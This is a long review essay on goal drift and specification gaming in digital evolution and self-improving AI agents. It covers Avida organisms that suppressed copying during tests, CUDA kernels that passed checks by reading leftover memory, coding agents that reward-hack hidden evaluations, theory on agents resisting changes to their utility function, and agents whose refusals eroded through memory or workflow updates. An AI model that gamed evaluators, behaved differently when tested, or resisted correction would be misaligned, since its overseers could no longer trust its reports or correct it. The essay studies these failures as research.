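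Ray wanted diversity and complexity. He got a good deal of diversity: one run of 2.56 billion instructions produced 1,180 sizes of organism, 367 of which reached a population of at least five. The evidence for growing complexity is weaker. The unrolled loop is more intricate than the ancestor's, but Ray's rule for sharing processor time worked against complexity in runs where it favoured small programs. Those runs ended with programs of a few dozen instructions, which got no smaller or larger. Ray conceded that Tierra fell far short of the Cambrian explosion.

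The organisms could change even with mutation switched off. When Ray switched it off to study a community without evolution, parasites kept scrambling code and new forms kept appearing, so he also had to require that offspring match their parents.

### Self-copiers from random code

Ray started Tierra with a self-copier he had written. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether one would appear on its own. They filled a memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes and treated each string as a program in a variant of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's location to the other's, or control a loop.

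In each round, or epoch, the system joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program for a limited number of steps, and separated the strings again without scoring them. A program could therefore rewrite itself and its partner.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-copiers took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. They detected takeovers by compressing the whole memory, because many copies of the same string compress far better than random bytes. A self-copier present by chance at the start could explain very few of these takeovers. In runs of only 128 epochs, self-copiers took over 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when the researchers planted one they had written. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation as with it. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one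 another.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same group at Google, revised this conclusion. Compression reveals self-copiers only after they have spread, so the researchers devised a test for single programs. It runs a program next to random strings for five generations, in parallel trials, and checks how many of its bytes reappear in the same places. They then compared different ways of finding the first self-copier:

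| Method | Average number of programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, bytes as common as those that interacting programs write | 1,700,000 |
| Random strings, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 grouped with the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it is the distance between a byte in the first string and the matching byte in the second. Interaction was better than completely blind sampling, but random sampling with a sensible mix of bytes was much faster. This fits Koza's earlier discovery of self-copying Lisp programs by random search, noted in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

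Self-copiers still needed to interact with other programs to spread, because a program in isolation has nothing to overwrite. When Knierim and colleagues restricted how programs could combine copied pieces of code, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

These experiments suggest that copying can become a selection criterion in any system where programs can overwrite one another, even if the designer never thought of it. Self-copiers may be rare, but one can be enough to take over. In the 2024 experiments, a single planted self-copier did so about one time in five. Whether self-copiers arise also seems to depend on the language. None arose in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, where the shortest self-copier the researchers could write took 60 bytes, or in a variant where 25 bytes were enough.

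Once self-copiers existed, they kept evolving. In a simulation of the Z80, a real processor, early self-copiers wrote to their neighbours a couple of bytes at a time. Self-copiers that used the processor's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory usually replaced these early ones.

In a version of the language Forth with one long shared memory, self-copiers tended to have a long stretch of idle code before a short working part. The system started running at random points, and starting in the middle of the working part usually caused an error. Idle code gave the system a harmless place to start. Longer programs made fewer copies, but idle code could still help a program leave descendants, as it can in genetic programming.

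### Core War with a language model

Kumar and colleagues returned to Core War with a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and alter the warriors. They selected warriors by a score that divides a fixed number of points evenly over the length of a battle and shares them at each moment among the warriors still running. If two warriors fight for 2 points and one dies halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5. Making copies of itself therefore helps a warrior only if doing so helps it survive or destroy its opponents.

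Without evolution, a warrior written by the model beat, on average, 1.7 per cent of 294 warriors written by people. The researchers then ran a separate evolutionary search against each of the 294. Between them, the resulting warriors could beat 89.1 per cent of the human-written ones, and beat or tie with 96.3 per cent. But the average evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 27.9 per cent. Each search had scored its warriors against a single opponent, and most of the winners were specialists.

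In a second experiment, each new warrior had to fight earlier champions from its own run. Over successive rounds, the champions did better against human-written warriors they had never met. In 96 independent runs, their behaviour also became more alike, although their code did not. When warriors faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest, there were 77 per cent fewer cycles in which warrior A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. One of the strongest warriors from these experiments beat 80 per cent of the human-written ones.

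Kumar and colleagues kept old champions in the contest, so warriors had to remain able to beat them. Tierra had no such archive. Once hyper-parasites had driven the parasites to extinction, defences against parasites no longer gave an advantage, and the programs that replaced the hyper-parasites were vulnerable to a new kind of cheat.

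## What happened when digital organisms were given tasks and limits?

Avida grew out of an attempt to make Tierra's organisms do arithmetic. In 1992 Chris Adami, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, wanted them to evolve their own way to add two numbers. Ofria and Wilke's *Avida* describes how he monitored the numbers each organism read and wrote, and gave extra processor time to organisms that output the sum of two of their inputs. They could use any time left over to copy themselves. Some simple tasks did evolve, but Tierra was a poor tool for controlled experiments. In 1993 Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined Adami to write a new system, Avida.

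### A score laid over copying

Each organism in Avida has its own memory and simulated processor, and occupies one cell of a grid. In most experiments, organisms can't read or write each other's code, so parasites like Tierra's can't form. Organisms still compete for space, because a newborn kills any organism already in the cell it takes over.

The experimenter adds a score called *merit*, which sets how fast an organism's processor runs. An organism with twice the merit of another runs twice as many instructions in the same time. The experimenter decides which tasks raise merit and by how much. Avida checks only whether an organism's output is correct for the inputs it read, not how the organism produced it.

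A task therefore benefits an organism only if it speeds up copying overall. Suppose an organism needs 200 instructions to copy itself, and a mutation adds a task that doubles its merit. If the task takes 50 extra instructions, the organism runs twice as fast but must execute 250 instructions per copy, so it copies itself 1.6 times as often as before. If the task takes 250 extra instructions, the organism copies itself only 0.89 times as often, and selection will tend to remove the task.

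Avida applies task bonuses only when an organism divides, and then to both the parent and the offspring. Ofria and Wilke explain that if bonuses took effect immediately, mutants that did tasks but never divided could take up all the processor time and stop the population from reproducing.

### How EQU evolved

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used this arrangement to study how evolution builds something complicated. Their target was a function called EQU, which compares two numbers of 32 binary digits and writes a 1 wherever the digits match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logical operation in the organisms' language was NAND, the opposite of AND. EQU needs at least five NANDs. With four-digit numbers, one way to do it is:

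```
X                       0011
Y                       0101
a = NAND of X and Y     1110    NAND
b = NAND of X and a     1101    (not X) or Y
c = NAND of Y and a     1011    X or (not Y)
d = NAND of b and c     0110    XOR: the digits differ
e = NAND of d and d     1001    EQU: the digits match
```

Every intermediate result here is a simpler function, and the researchers rewarded those as well. The reward doubled with each extra NAND that a function required:

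| Functions | Fewest NANDs | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR with one input reversed | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND with one input reversed | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

Each run began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen of the instructions handled copying and the other 35 did nothing. After about 16,000 generations, EQU had evolved in 23 of 50 runs. In another 50 runs the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, although those populations produced more distinct programs on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million).

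No single simpler function was essential for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues also tried all 36 ways of withholding the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, with ten runs of each. EQU evolved in at least one of the ten runs every time, and in 124 of the 360 runs overall. That is 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when they rewarded every function, a difference that could be due to chance.

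They also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, and 18 of the earlier steps had been harmful. The 110th, one of the worst, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting program. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the 110th mutation, EQU disappeared, so the harmful step had been necessary. The 111th mutation also cost the lineage AND. Losing NAND and AND cut merit by factors of 2 and 4, but gaining EQU raised it by a factor of 32, so merit rose fourfold over the two steps.

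In five of the 23 successful runs, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that harmful mutation. A rule that discarded every organism worse than its parent would have ended those three lineages just before they succeeded. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker agents in its archive for much the same reason.

The reward worked here because the test measured almost exactly what the researchers wanted. An organism had to get all 32 digits right, which a random guess would do about once in four billion tries. The organisms received random numbers, so they couldn't store an answer in advance. The researchers didn't care how an organism computed EQU, so any method that passed was a real success.

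The designers also knew a good deal about how EQU could evolve, and they chose to reward functions it could build on. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" and answer that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a fair reply about biology, but someone who wants a program to reach an unfamiliar goal may not know which intermediate stages to reward.

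Even with those rewards, 27 of the 50 runs failed to evolve EQU. Discover magazine (2005) reports that Ofria later repeated the experiment with a limited supply of numbers for each task, so the reward for a task shrank as more organisms did it. EQU then evolved in every run, in about a fifth of the time. Ofria suspected that the limit helped by letting several kinds of organism coexist, which gave evolution more starting points.

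### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

In another experiment, Ofria tried to stop organisms from getting faster. He was studying how they cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to separate the benefit of doing tasks from the benefit of withstanding mutations. According to Lehman and colleagues, he set Avida to pause at every mutation and run the mutant alone in a test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, it stayed in the population.

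Copying rates should never have risen under this rule. They stayed level at first, and then they began to climb.

The fault was in the test's inputs, which were the same numbers every time, while the population received random ones. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they read the test's numbers. They therefore appeared no faster than their parents, and the system let them through. In the population, they did their tasks and copied themselves quickly.

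This didn't require an organism to have any notion of a test. Suppose the test always supplied 7 and 12. The system would have deleted a mutant that performed a new task on every pair of numbers, because it would have measured as faster. A mutant whose code happened to fail on 7 and 12 but worked on most other pairs would have survived, and it would have spread because competition in the population favoured organisms that did well on those other pairs.

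In Ofria's earlier account in Discover, the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, whereas in the later version they stopped replicating. The remedy of deleting every mutant that failed to reproduce in the test would have caught organisms that stopped replicating, but not those that only skipped the tasks.

Ofria's first correction was to give the test the same random mix of numbers as the population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Organisms now used the randomness of the inputs to perform tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of not doing it during the test. If it passed, it could copy itself faster in the population. The system tested only mutants, so its exact copies faced no test.

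The fix that finally worked was to track copying rates down each lineage and remove, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer survive by getting lucky in a single trial.

Ofria's rule had a loophole because an organism that behaved well in the test could behave differently outside it. The test measured each organism's behaviour correctly, and no organism altered the result. The limit was also harder to maintain than the EQU reward. An organism that computed EQU copied itself faster, so the reward and the competition for space favoured the same organisms. Ofria's limit opposed that competition, so any mutation that sped up copying and got past the test would spread.

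### Scores met to the letter

The collection by Lehman and colleagues has many simpler cases in which the scoring rule stayed the same and programs scored well in ways nobody wanted. In a 1994 study, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures built from blocks that could move over land. He scored each creature by its average speed during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some did somersaults to travel further. A thin tower 10 metres high that topples sideways moves its centre about 5 metres, which averages half a metre per second, and a tower twice as high averages twice that speed. Sims fixed this by giving the creatures time to fall before he began to measure.

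Peter Krcah had more trouble with jumping. His first score was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few evolved into tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so standing still earned nothing. Some creatures still improved their scores nearly tenfold without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung high into the air.

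GenProg, the repair software that made a sorting program return an empty list, scores each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. A person repairing the code would be unlikely to throw away the data, so the test writers had no reason to check for missing items. Comparing the items in the output with those in the input would have caught the problem. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Lehman and colleagues say that better scoring, or a ban on certain behaviour, eventually produced working repairs in these cases.

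In a study of learning by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, simulated animals earned rewards for eating food and avoiding poison. The researchers changed which objects were poisonous in every generation, so that each animal would have to learn which were safe during its life. Networks with almost no connections did very well while ignoring most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so an animal could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last been right. The researchers solved the problem by putting the items in random order. As in Ofria's experiment, a fixed pattern in the inputs had let organisms pass the test without doing what it was meant to test.

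Correcting a flawed scoring model doesn't always work. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model to score each one. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model, the search produced a result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

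### Faster code from language models

An evolutionary search still depends on its evaluator when a language model writes the variants. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing *kernels*, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Language models proposed kernels, and the system scored each one by how much faster it ran than the standard version in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Each kernel's output also had to match the standard version's.

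Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer could deliver speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outsiders could not confirm them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana AI had used, describes how a kernel can exploit memory in this way. The evaluator runs the standard version, which leaves the right answer in memory. The evaluator then runs a kernel that does nothing, and looks for its output in the same place. It finds the right answer still there, so the kernel passes with a running time of almost zero.

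A revised paper from Sakana AI shows how much such flaws could inflate the results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of their search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times after they excluded the tasks they judged flawed.

Two of their examples show that the flaw could be in the task itself. One kernel multiplied a diagonal matrix (a square table of numbers that are all zero except along the diagonal) by another matrix. It ran 51 times faster than the standard version, which didn't take advantage of the zeros. The kernel multiplied each row of the other matrix by a single number, which gives the right answer. Lange and colleagues include it among their "cheating" kernels, but the word seems harsh, since a good programmer would do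 the same. The mistake was to compare the kernel with an inefficient program.

The other kernel was about 124 times faster. Near the end, its task applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. Each list here contained only one number, so the result was always 1, regardless of the earlier steps. The kernel wrote in the 1 directly. Its code still included the long calculation that should have come first, but nothing used the result, so the compiler could omit it. The answer was again correct, but the speedup did not come from a faster way of doing the calculation.

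Lange and colleagues excluded tasks whose outputs were close to zero, hardly varied or barely depended on the input, and used a language model to find inefficient standard versions. They also built a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings and measures its speed in more than one way. Before a kernel ran on the hardware, three language-model reviewers checked it for compilation, memory and numerical errors. In tuning, they were right 73 to 82 per cent of the time, so they could screen out bad kernels but couldn't replace the tests.

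The best speedup on the new benchmark was about 2.5 times. The correctness test had become broader, but the search still measured speed at only one input size, and the kernels for two of the simpler tasks lost some of their advantage at other sizes.

The Scaling Intelligence Lab also repaired many of the tasks in KernelBench, and warns that new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect. It therefore recommends checking whether a kernel appears to run faster than the hardware allows, which doesn't require anticipating the exploit. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the number format used, so the multiplication must take at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that appears to finish sooner cannot have done all the work in that time. The check catches only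 impossible speeds, so a kernel that skipped a tenth of the work could still pass.

### How often does this happen?

Lehman and colleagues can't say how often digital evolution surprises researchers, because nobody counted the experiments in which it did what the researcher expected. They asked for stories of surprises on mailing lists for people in the field and published 32 of the 90 they received. If those 90 came from 1,000 experiments, surprises turned up in at least 9 per cent of them, but the figure could be as low as 0.09 per cent if they came from 100,000.

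Many stories also went unreported. Researchers usually fix a faulty score and publish only the final experiment, and Lehman and colleagues suspect that people have already forgotten many cases, so the true rate could be much higher than the submissions suggest. Not all 32 stories were about failure. In one, a six-legged robot had to walk without its feet touching the ground, which the researchers thought impossible. It turned over and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, but the collection shows only that it happens in many kinds of system. They suggest surveying researchers next.

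*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested language models that improve code step by step, showing them one set of evaluations and hiding another. In 73.8 per cent of attempts on KernelBench and 46.8 per cent on a second benchmark, ALE-Bench, the agent's code improved on the visible evaluations but not on the hidden ones. This happened more often in longer searches, rising from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100.

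This measure is broader than the cases in the Lehman collection. It includes kernels that return someone else's answer and kernels that fit the visible input sizes too closely. In both cases the user gets a better score without getting better code. The study also had the agents criticise their own work, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in the score. In some settings this lowered the rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points. On ALE-Bench it did not consistently lower the rate, and in some settings the rate went up.

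## What have later writers concluded from these episodes?

Most later writing about these systems concerns EURISKO, and writers have drawn nearly opposite lessons from the same few runs. They disagree about why the program stopped improving and whether a more capable program would have kept a rule like H59.

### Did EURISKO know too little?

Lenat concluded that his programs lacked knowledge. According to an article on the forum LessWrong, he had to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics for every field where he wanted to use EURISKO. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down millions of common-sense facts and concepts for a program to reason with. He planned for people to enter knowledge until the system had enough to read and learn for itself.

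Lenat (1995) writes that the Cyc project deliberately avoided "free-lunch tactics" such as automatic machine learning. He thought progress in that area would create demand for something like Cyc. To understand "the box is in the pen", for example, a reader has to know that a pen can be an enclosure and that boxes don't fit inside a writing pen.

The record partly supports him, since EURISKO's limited knowledge of programming helps to explain the bugs it put into its own code. But a change of format rescued EURISKO. Storing its heuristics in small labelled slots made them editable, although the program had learned nothing new about any subject.

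Language models have since acquired much common-sense knowledge through the kind of automatic learning that Lenat set aside. He seems to have been right that programs needed this knowledge, but wrong about how they would get it. But knowledge hasn't prevented goal drift. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a language model with far more knowledge than EURISKO had, and it still produced an agent that improved its measured result without solving the problem.

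### Yudkowsky and Hanson on running out of steam

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts from a 2008 argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly.

In the 2008 post *Recursion Magic*, Yudkowsky argues that the outcome depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Suppose a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, makes itself 20 per cent faster and uses the time saved to look for more speedups. If each round gains a fifth as much as the last, the total speedup goes from 20 to 24 to 24.8 per cent and never passes 25.

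EURISKO could change even the rules that changed its rules, which Yudkowsky considered more recursive than anything before it, yet it "ran out of steam". He thinks this happened because its changes were either blind or produced by simple procedures. It lacked what he calls insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. On this reading, EURISKO's failure is little reassurance about a program with insight, because each improvement such a program made might lead to several more. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises a post he wrote a week later, in which he predicts that a capable process applied to itself will either level off or improve very rapidly, with almost no chance of anything in between.

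Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, which Hanson found "quite plausible". If knowledge matters more than architecture, a better architecture is less likely to produce a sudden jump. Hanson also thought history was evidence against such jumps. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools, and led a skilled team that did so. The team had working hypertext and video conferencing by 1968, but its tools didn't make it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

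Lenat documented AM's decline in detail, but he published no curve of EURISKO's discoveries against its running time. It is therefore unclear whether the eleven valuable heuristics from 500 hours of mathematics were the start of a slow improvement or the last of the easy discoveries. Such a curve would also have reflected Lenat's work as well as the program's, since he weeded its rules.

Newer systems fit rather poorly with the prediction that self-improvement either stalls or explodes. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its benchmark score, a result between those extremes. However, its language model never changed, so the system modified only part of itself.

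### Would a capable program guard its own goal?

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about how fast a program could improve, while the AI researcher Steve Omohundro asked what it would do with its goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a talk from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) argues that a sufficiently capable system will try to protect its utility function. If a system that loves books can foresee that a change would make it burn them, it will reject the change, because burning books is terrible by its present standard.

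Omohundro's example of counterfeit success is a chess-playing robot that stores its number of wins in a register. If its utility function is to maximize that number, the robot can stop playing and increase the number directly. If the function refers to games won in the world, increasing the number achieves nothing. H59 exploited an arrangement like the first, in which success was measured by a stored number.

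He also explains why a program without foresight is a poor guide to how a program with foresight would behave. Evolution and economic competition remove only the weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting, while a system that studies its own design can also consider weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. On this view, H59 was a symptom of EURISKO's limited ability, and a more capable program would have predicted that a false record would spoil its later choices.

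Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might directly reward its own alteration, or take up so much storage that the system benefits from deleting unused parts. A system might also adopt a desire to take revenge even at a loss to itself, and show this desire to its rivals to deter attacks.

*AI prediction case study 5* objects that the general claim, that almost every powerful system will behave in this way, needs more assumptions. Humans are intelligent, but they don't maximise expected utility and don't often try to become more rational, and some deliberately avoid it. The objection is fair, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that a system would guard its goal if it planned consistently and understood its own workings.

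Tomasik (2014) suggests that an agent may leave its reward signal alone either because it is too dumb to fake it or because it is smart enough to see what it would lose by doing so. He calls the argument speculative. If he is right, the agents most likely to tamper with their reward are those in between, such as EURISKO, which could find a way to edit the record but could not work out what it would lose.

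### When an agent keeps its utility function

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument. At each step in the model, an agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function (or the *policy*, its rule for choosing actions) that it will have at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time, and it knows what each one does.

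Let u₁ be the present utility function and u₂, u₃ and so on the functions the agent will have later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by the total that each tries to maximise:

```
hedonistic    u₂(step 1) + γ u₃(step 2) + γ² u₄(step 3) + ...
ignorant      u₁(step 1) + γ u₁(step 2) + γ² u₁(step 3) + ...
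realistic     u₁(step 1) + γ u₁(step 2) + γ² u₁(step 3) + ...
```

The agents in the last two lines make different predictions, although the lines look identical. An ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will choose every later action, even if it modifies itself now. A realistic agent predicts that each later action will come from the policy it has at that time.

Suppose an agent plays a long series of chess games. Its utility function gives 1 for each reported win and 0 otherwise, and it wins 60 per cent of the time. It has two options. It can keep this function, or replace it with one that always gives 1. After a replacement it would have no reason to play well, and would win only 10 per cent of its games from the second one on. With γ = 0.9, the weights on all the games add up to 10:

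| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of replacing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent judges the future by the new function, which gives every outcome the maximum score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change because it expects to keep winning 60 per cent of its games. The realistic agent expects the change to yield 0.6 from the first game and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 from the rest, so it rejects the change.

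Everitt and colleagues prove this in general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always gives 1 is an optimal choice. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself and may do serious damage by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. This holds even if the utility function includes no penalty for self-modification, so the agent can still make worthwhile changes, such as speeding up its code.

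The same property makes a realistic agent hard to correct. If the designers made a mistake in the original function and want to change it, the agent will resist, because adopting the new function would lead to worse results as measured by the original.

### Which kind of agent was EURISKO?

EURISKO matches none of the three agents closely, because it didn't predict the total value of a change before making it. It tried what its heuristics proposed and later favoured whatever had a high Worth. It was most like the ignorant agent when it made changes. The heuristic that replaced EQUAL with EQ in its code took no account of how the altered program would behave.

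EURISKO was closer to the hedonistic agent in how it selected what to keep, because it evaluated each rule using its current records and rules, including any that the rule itself had altered. H12′ was an exception, because EURISKO evaluated that edit with a test the edit had not changed.

The theorem doesn't apply to H59, because H59 falsified the input to a calculation without changing the calculation itself. Everitt and colleagues point out this limit. Their realistic chess agent won't replace its utility function, but it might alter the chess program so that it reports every game after the first as a win. The agent's present utility function values that at 0.6 + 9 = 9.6, compared with 6 for playing. Foresight makes this agent more likely to tamper, because it can work out that tampering yields more utility.

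*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* analyses this problem by considering four kinds of agent that can control their own inputs. This control undermined the utility functions of the agents that sought reward, a particular goal or correct predictions. Only the agent that sought knowledge behaved as intended. Omohundro's remedy is to define utility in terms of the world instead of a register. This would remove the incentive to manipulate the register, but Everitt and colleagues list how to define good utility functions as an open question.

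### Small errors that grow

The theorem also assumes that the agent always picks the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that it fails without this assumption. They consider an agent that may pick any option whose value is within a small amount ε of the best. After t steps of possible self-modification, the value it stands to lose from then on can be as large as

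```
ε / γ^(t−1),   up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ)
```

If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent can lose at most 10. The possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 6.8 by step 41, and the full 10 by step 45.

Discounting causes the growth. If a change will lose the agent 6.8 units forty steps from now, that loss counts as only 6.8 × 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.1, when the agent evaluates it today. The agent can therefore accept the change as a tolerable error, even though its later self would lose most of what it could have had, as measured by the original function.

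Mistakes about the world or the goal don't grow in this way if the agent still optimises perfectly. In this example, an agent whose utility function is off by at most 0.1 at each step can lose up to 2 units, however long it runs. It keeps its slightly wrong goal for the same reason that a realistic agent keeps a correct one.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate so badly. Their model also leaves out outside correction. EURISKO was a very imperfect optimiser, but Lenat reviewed it every morning. The model describes a system running unattended, and Lenat never reported such a run.

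### Did selection have a goal to lose?

The stories that Lehman and colleagues collected suggest another reading, in which "goal drift" is the wrong description because selection has no goal that could drift. It keeps whatever scores or copies well, from the start of a run to the end. If the result disappoints, the person who wrote the score failed to specify what they wanted. Karl Sims's measure of speed, for example, rewarded towers that fell over.

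This reading fits loopholes well and directs attention to something the designer can change, but it fits H59 less well. Judging a rule by the discoveries it had made was reasonable, and a better formula for turning discoveries into Worth would have been just as easy to exploit. One could count the editable record as part of a bad specification, but the term would then cover every design fault and no longer help the designer find the problem.

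Bloat is a harder case for both sides, because the programs grew under a score that was correct but didn't measure size. Calling this a missing specification or a drifting result is partly a choice of words. The practical question is whether a sound score on one thing lets something else change unnoticed. Researchers have now measured this in agents that use language models.

### What happens when present agents update themselves

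*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that an agent brings about while improving itself, with no attacker involved. The paper tested agents that update their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), memory, tools, or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow).

In the main memory experiment, a coding agent worked on real software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those notes. In the workflow experiment, a search program spent 20 rounds improving how another agent solved ordinary coding problems, and the researchers gave the result the same kind of harmful requests. They also tried adding a short instruction to each agent as a remedy:

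| What the agent updated | Refusals before | Refusals after | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The improved workflow looked harmless. It made three attempts and combined them, and the combining step tended to select the most detailed answer. If each attempt independently refused 36.3 per cent of the time, and the last step always selected an answer over a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did, which is 0.363³, or about 5 per cent, of requests. Attempts at the same request aren't really independent, so the close match with 5.6 per cent may be luck. But the calculation shows how a sensible way to get better code could remove most refusals without any change to the model.

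Both results fit the definition of goal drift if the designers wanted a useful agent that still refused harmful requests. The score covered only coding. For the memory result, however, Shao and colleagues compared the agent's notes only with no notes, so part of the fall might come from adding any long text about programming.

Updating the weights had a more gradual effect. One method has a model invent coding tasks and then train on its attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of two such models every 10 steps for 200 steps, and the scores declined steadily. Safety fell even when the training material contained nothing harmful. Further safety training raised one model's score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, which was still below its original score.

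Memory could also change an agent abruptly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved well until round 60 and then got worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. This was a loophole because the customer's rating was real but didn't account for the shop's interests.

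To test more models, the researchers wrote 40 cases by hand, each with a history of past successes and failures and a new request. In one case, a medical agent that had succeeded in the past by reassuring patients recommended deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the misleading pattern in more than 60 per cent of cases. None did so without the histories. Because people wrote the histories, the results show how easily a bad memory can mislead an agent, but not how often agents form such memories by themselves.

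The tool experiments are weaker evidence of drift. Across eight models, agents created or reused a tool unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of tests. But this figure has no baseline, and an agent that wrote new code for every task might do no better. In another test, agents had to decide whether to adopt software with hidden malicious code, and the best agent refused only 7.28 per cent of the time. Failing to spot the danger is a serious fault, but the agents had not drifted.

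An agent's library of saved tools could still produce drift over a longer run. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how an agent reuses saved tools on tasks that look similar, so a flaw in an early tool can spread into sensitive work as the library grows.

### Foresight and protected evaluators

These agents are relevant to the dispute about foresight but don't settle it. Unlike EURISKO, a language model can explain why refunding every customer would ruin a shop. When the researchers told the models to treat memories as references and decide for themselves, the average rate of unsafe choices fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent, so the models already had some of the necessary judgment but weren't using it. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the seven models and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, despite its strong general abilities, so capability alone didn't determine the result.

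Omohundro could reply that none of the agents had considered whether to accept the changes made to it. Software added the notes or rearranged the workflow, and the model worked with the result. His argument concerns a system that examines a proposed change and predicts how it would affect the system's goal. A fair test would show an agent the change in advance, let it refuse, and compare its later behaviour with that of an agent that had no choice.

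The other dispute is whether putting the evaluator out of the program's reach is enough. By Lenat's account, a small protected layer dealt with tricks like H59. Omohundro doubts that such barriers would hold against a capable system, which would treat them as problems to solve. A system that couldn't edit its own code, for example, might build a second program to do the forbidden work. EURISKO is weak evidence against him, because it found its tricks by trial and didn't plan ways around a barrier.

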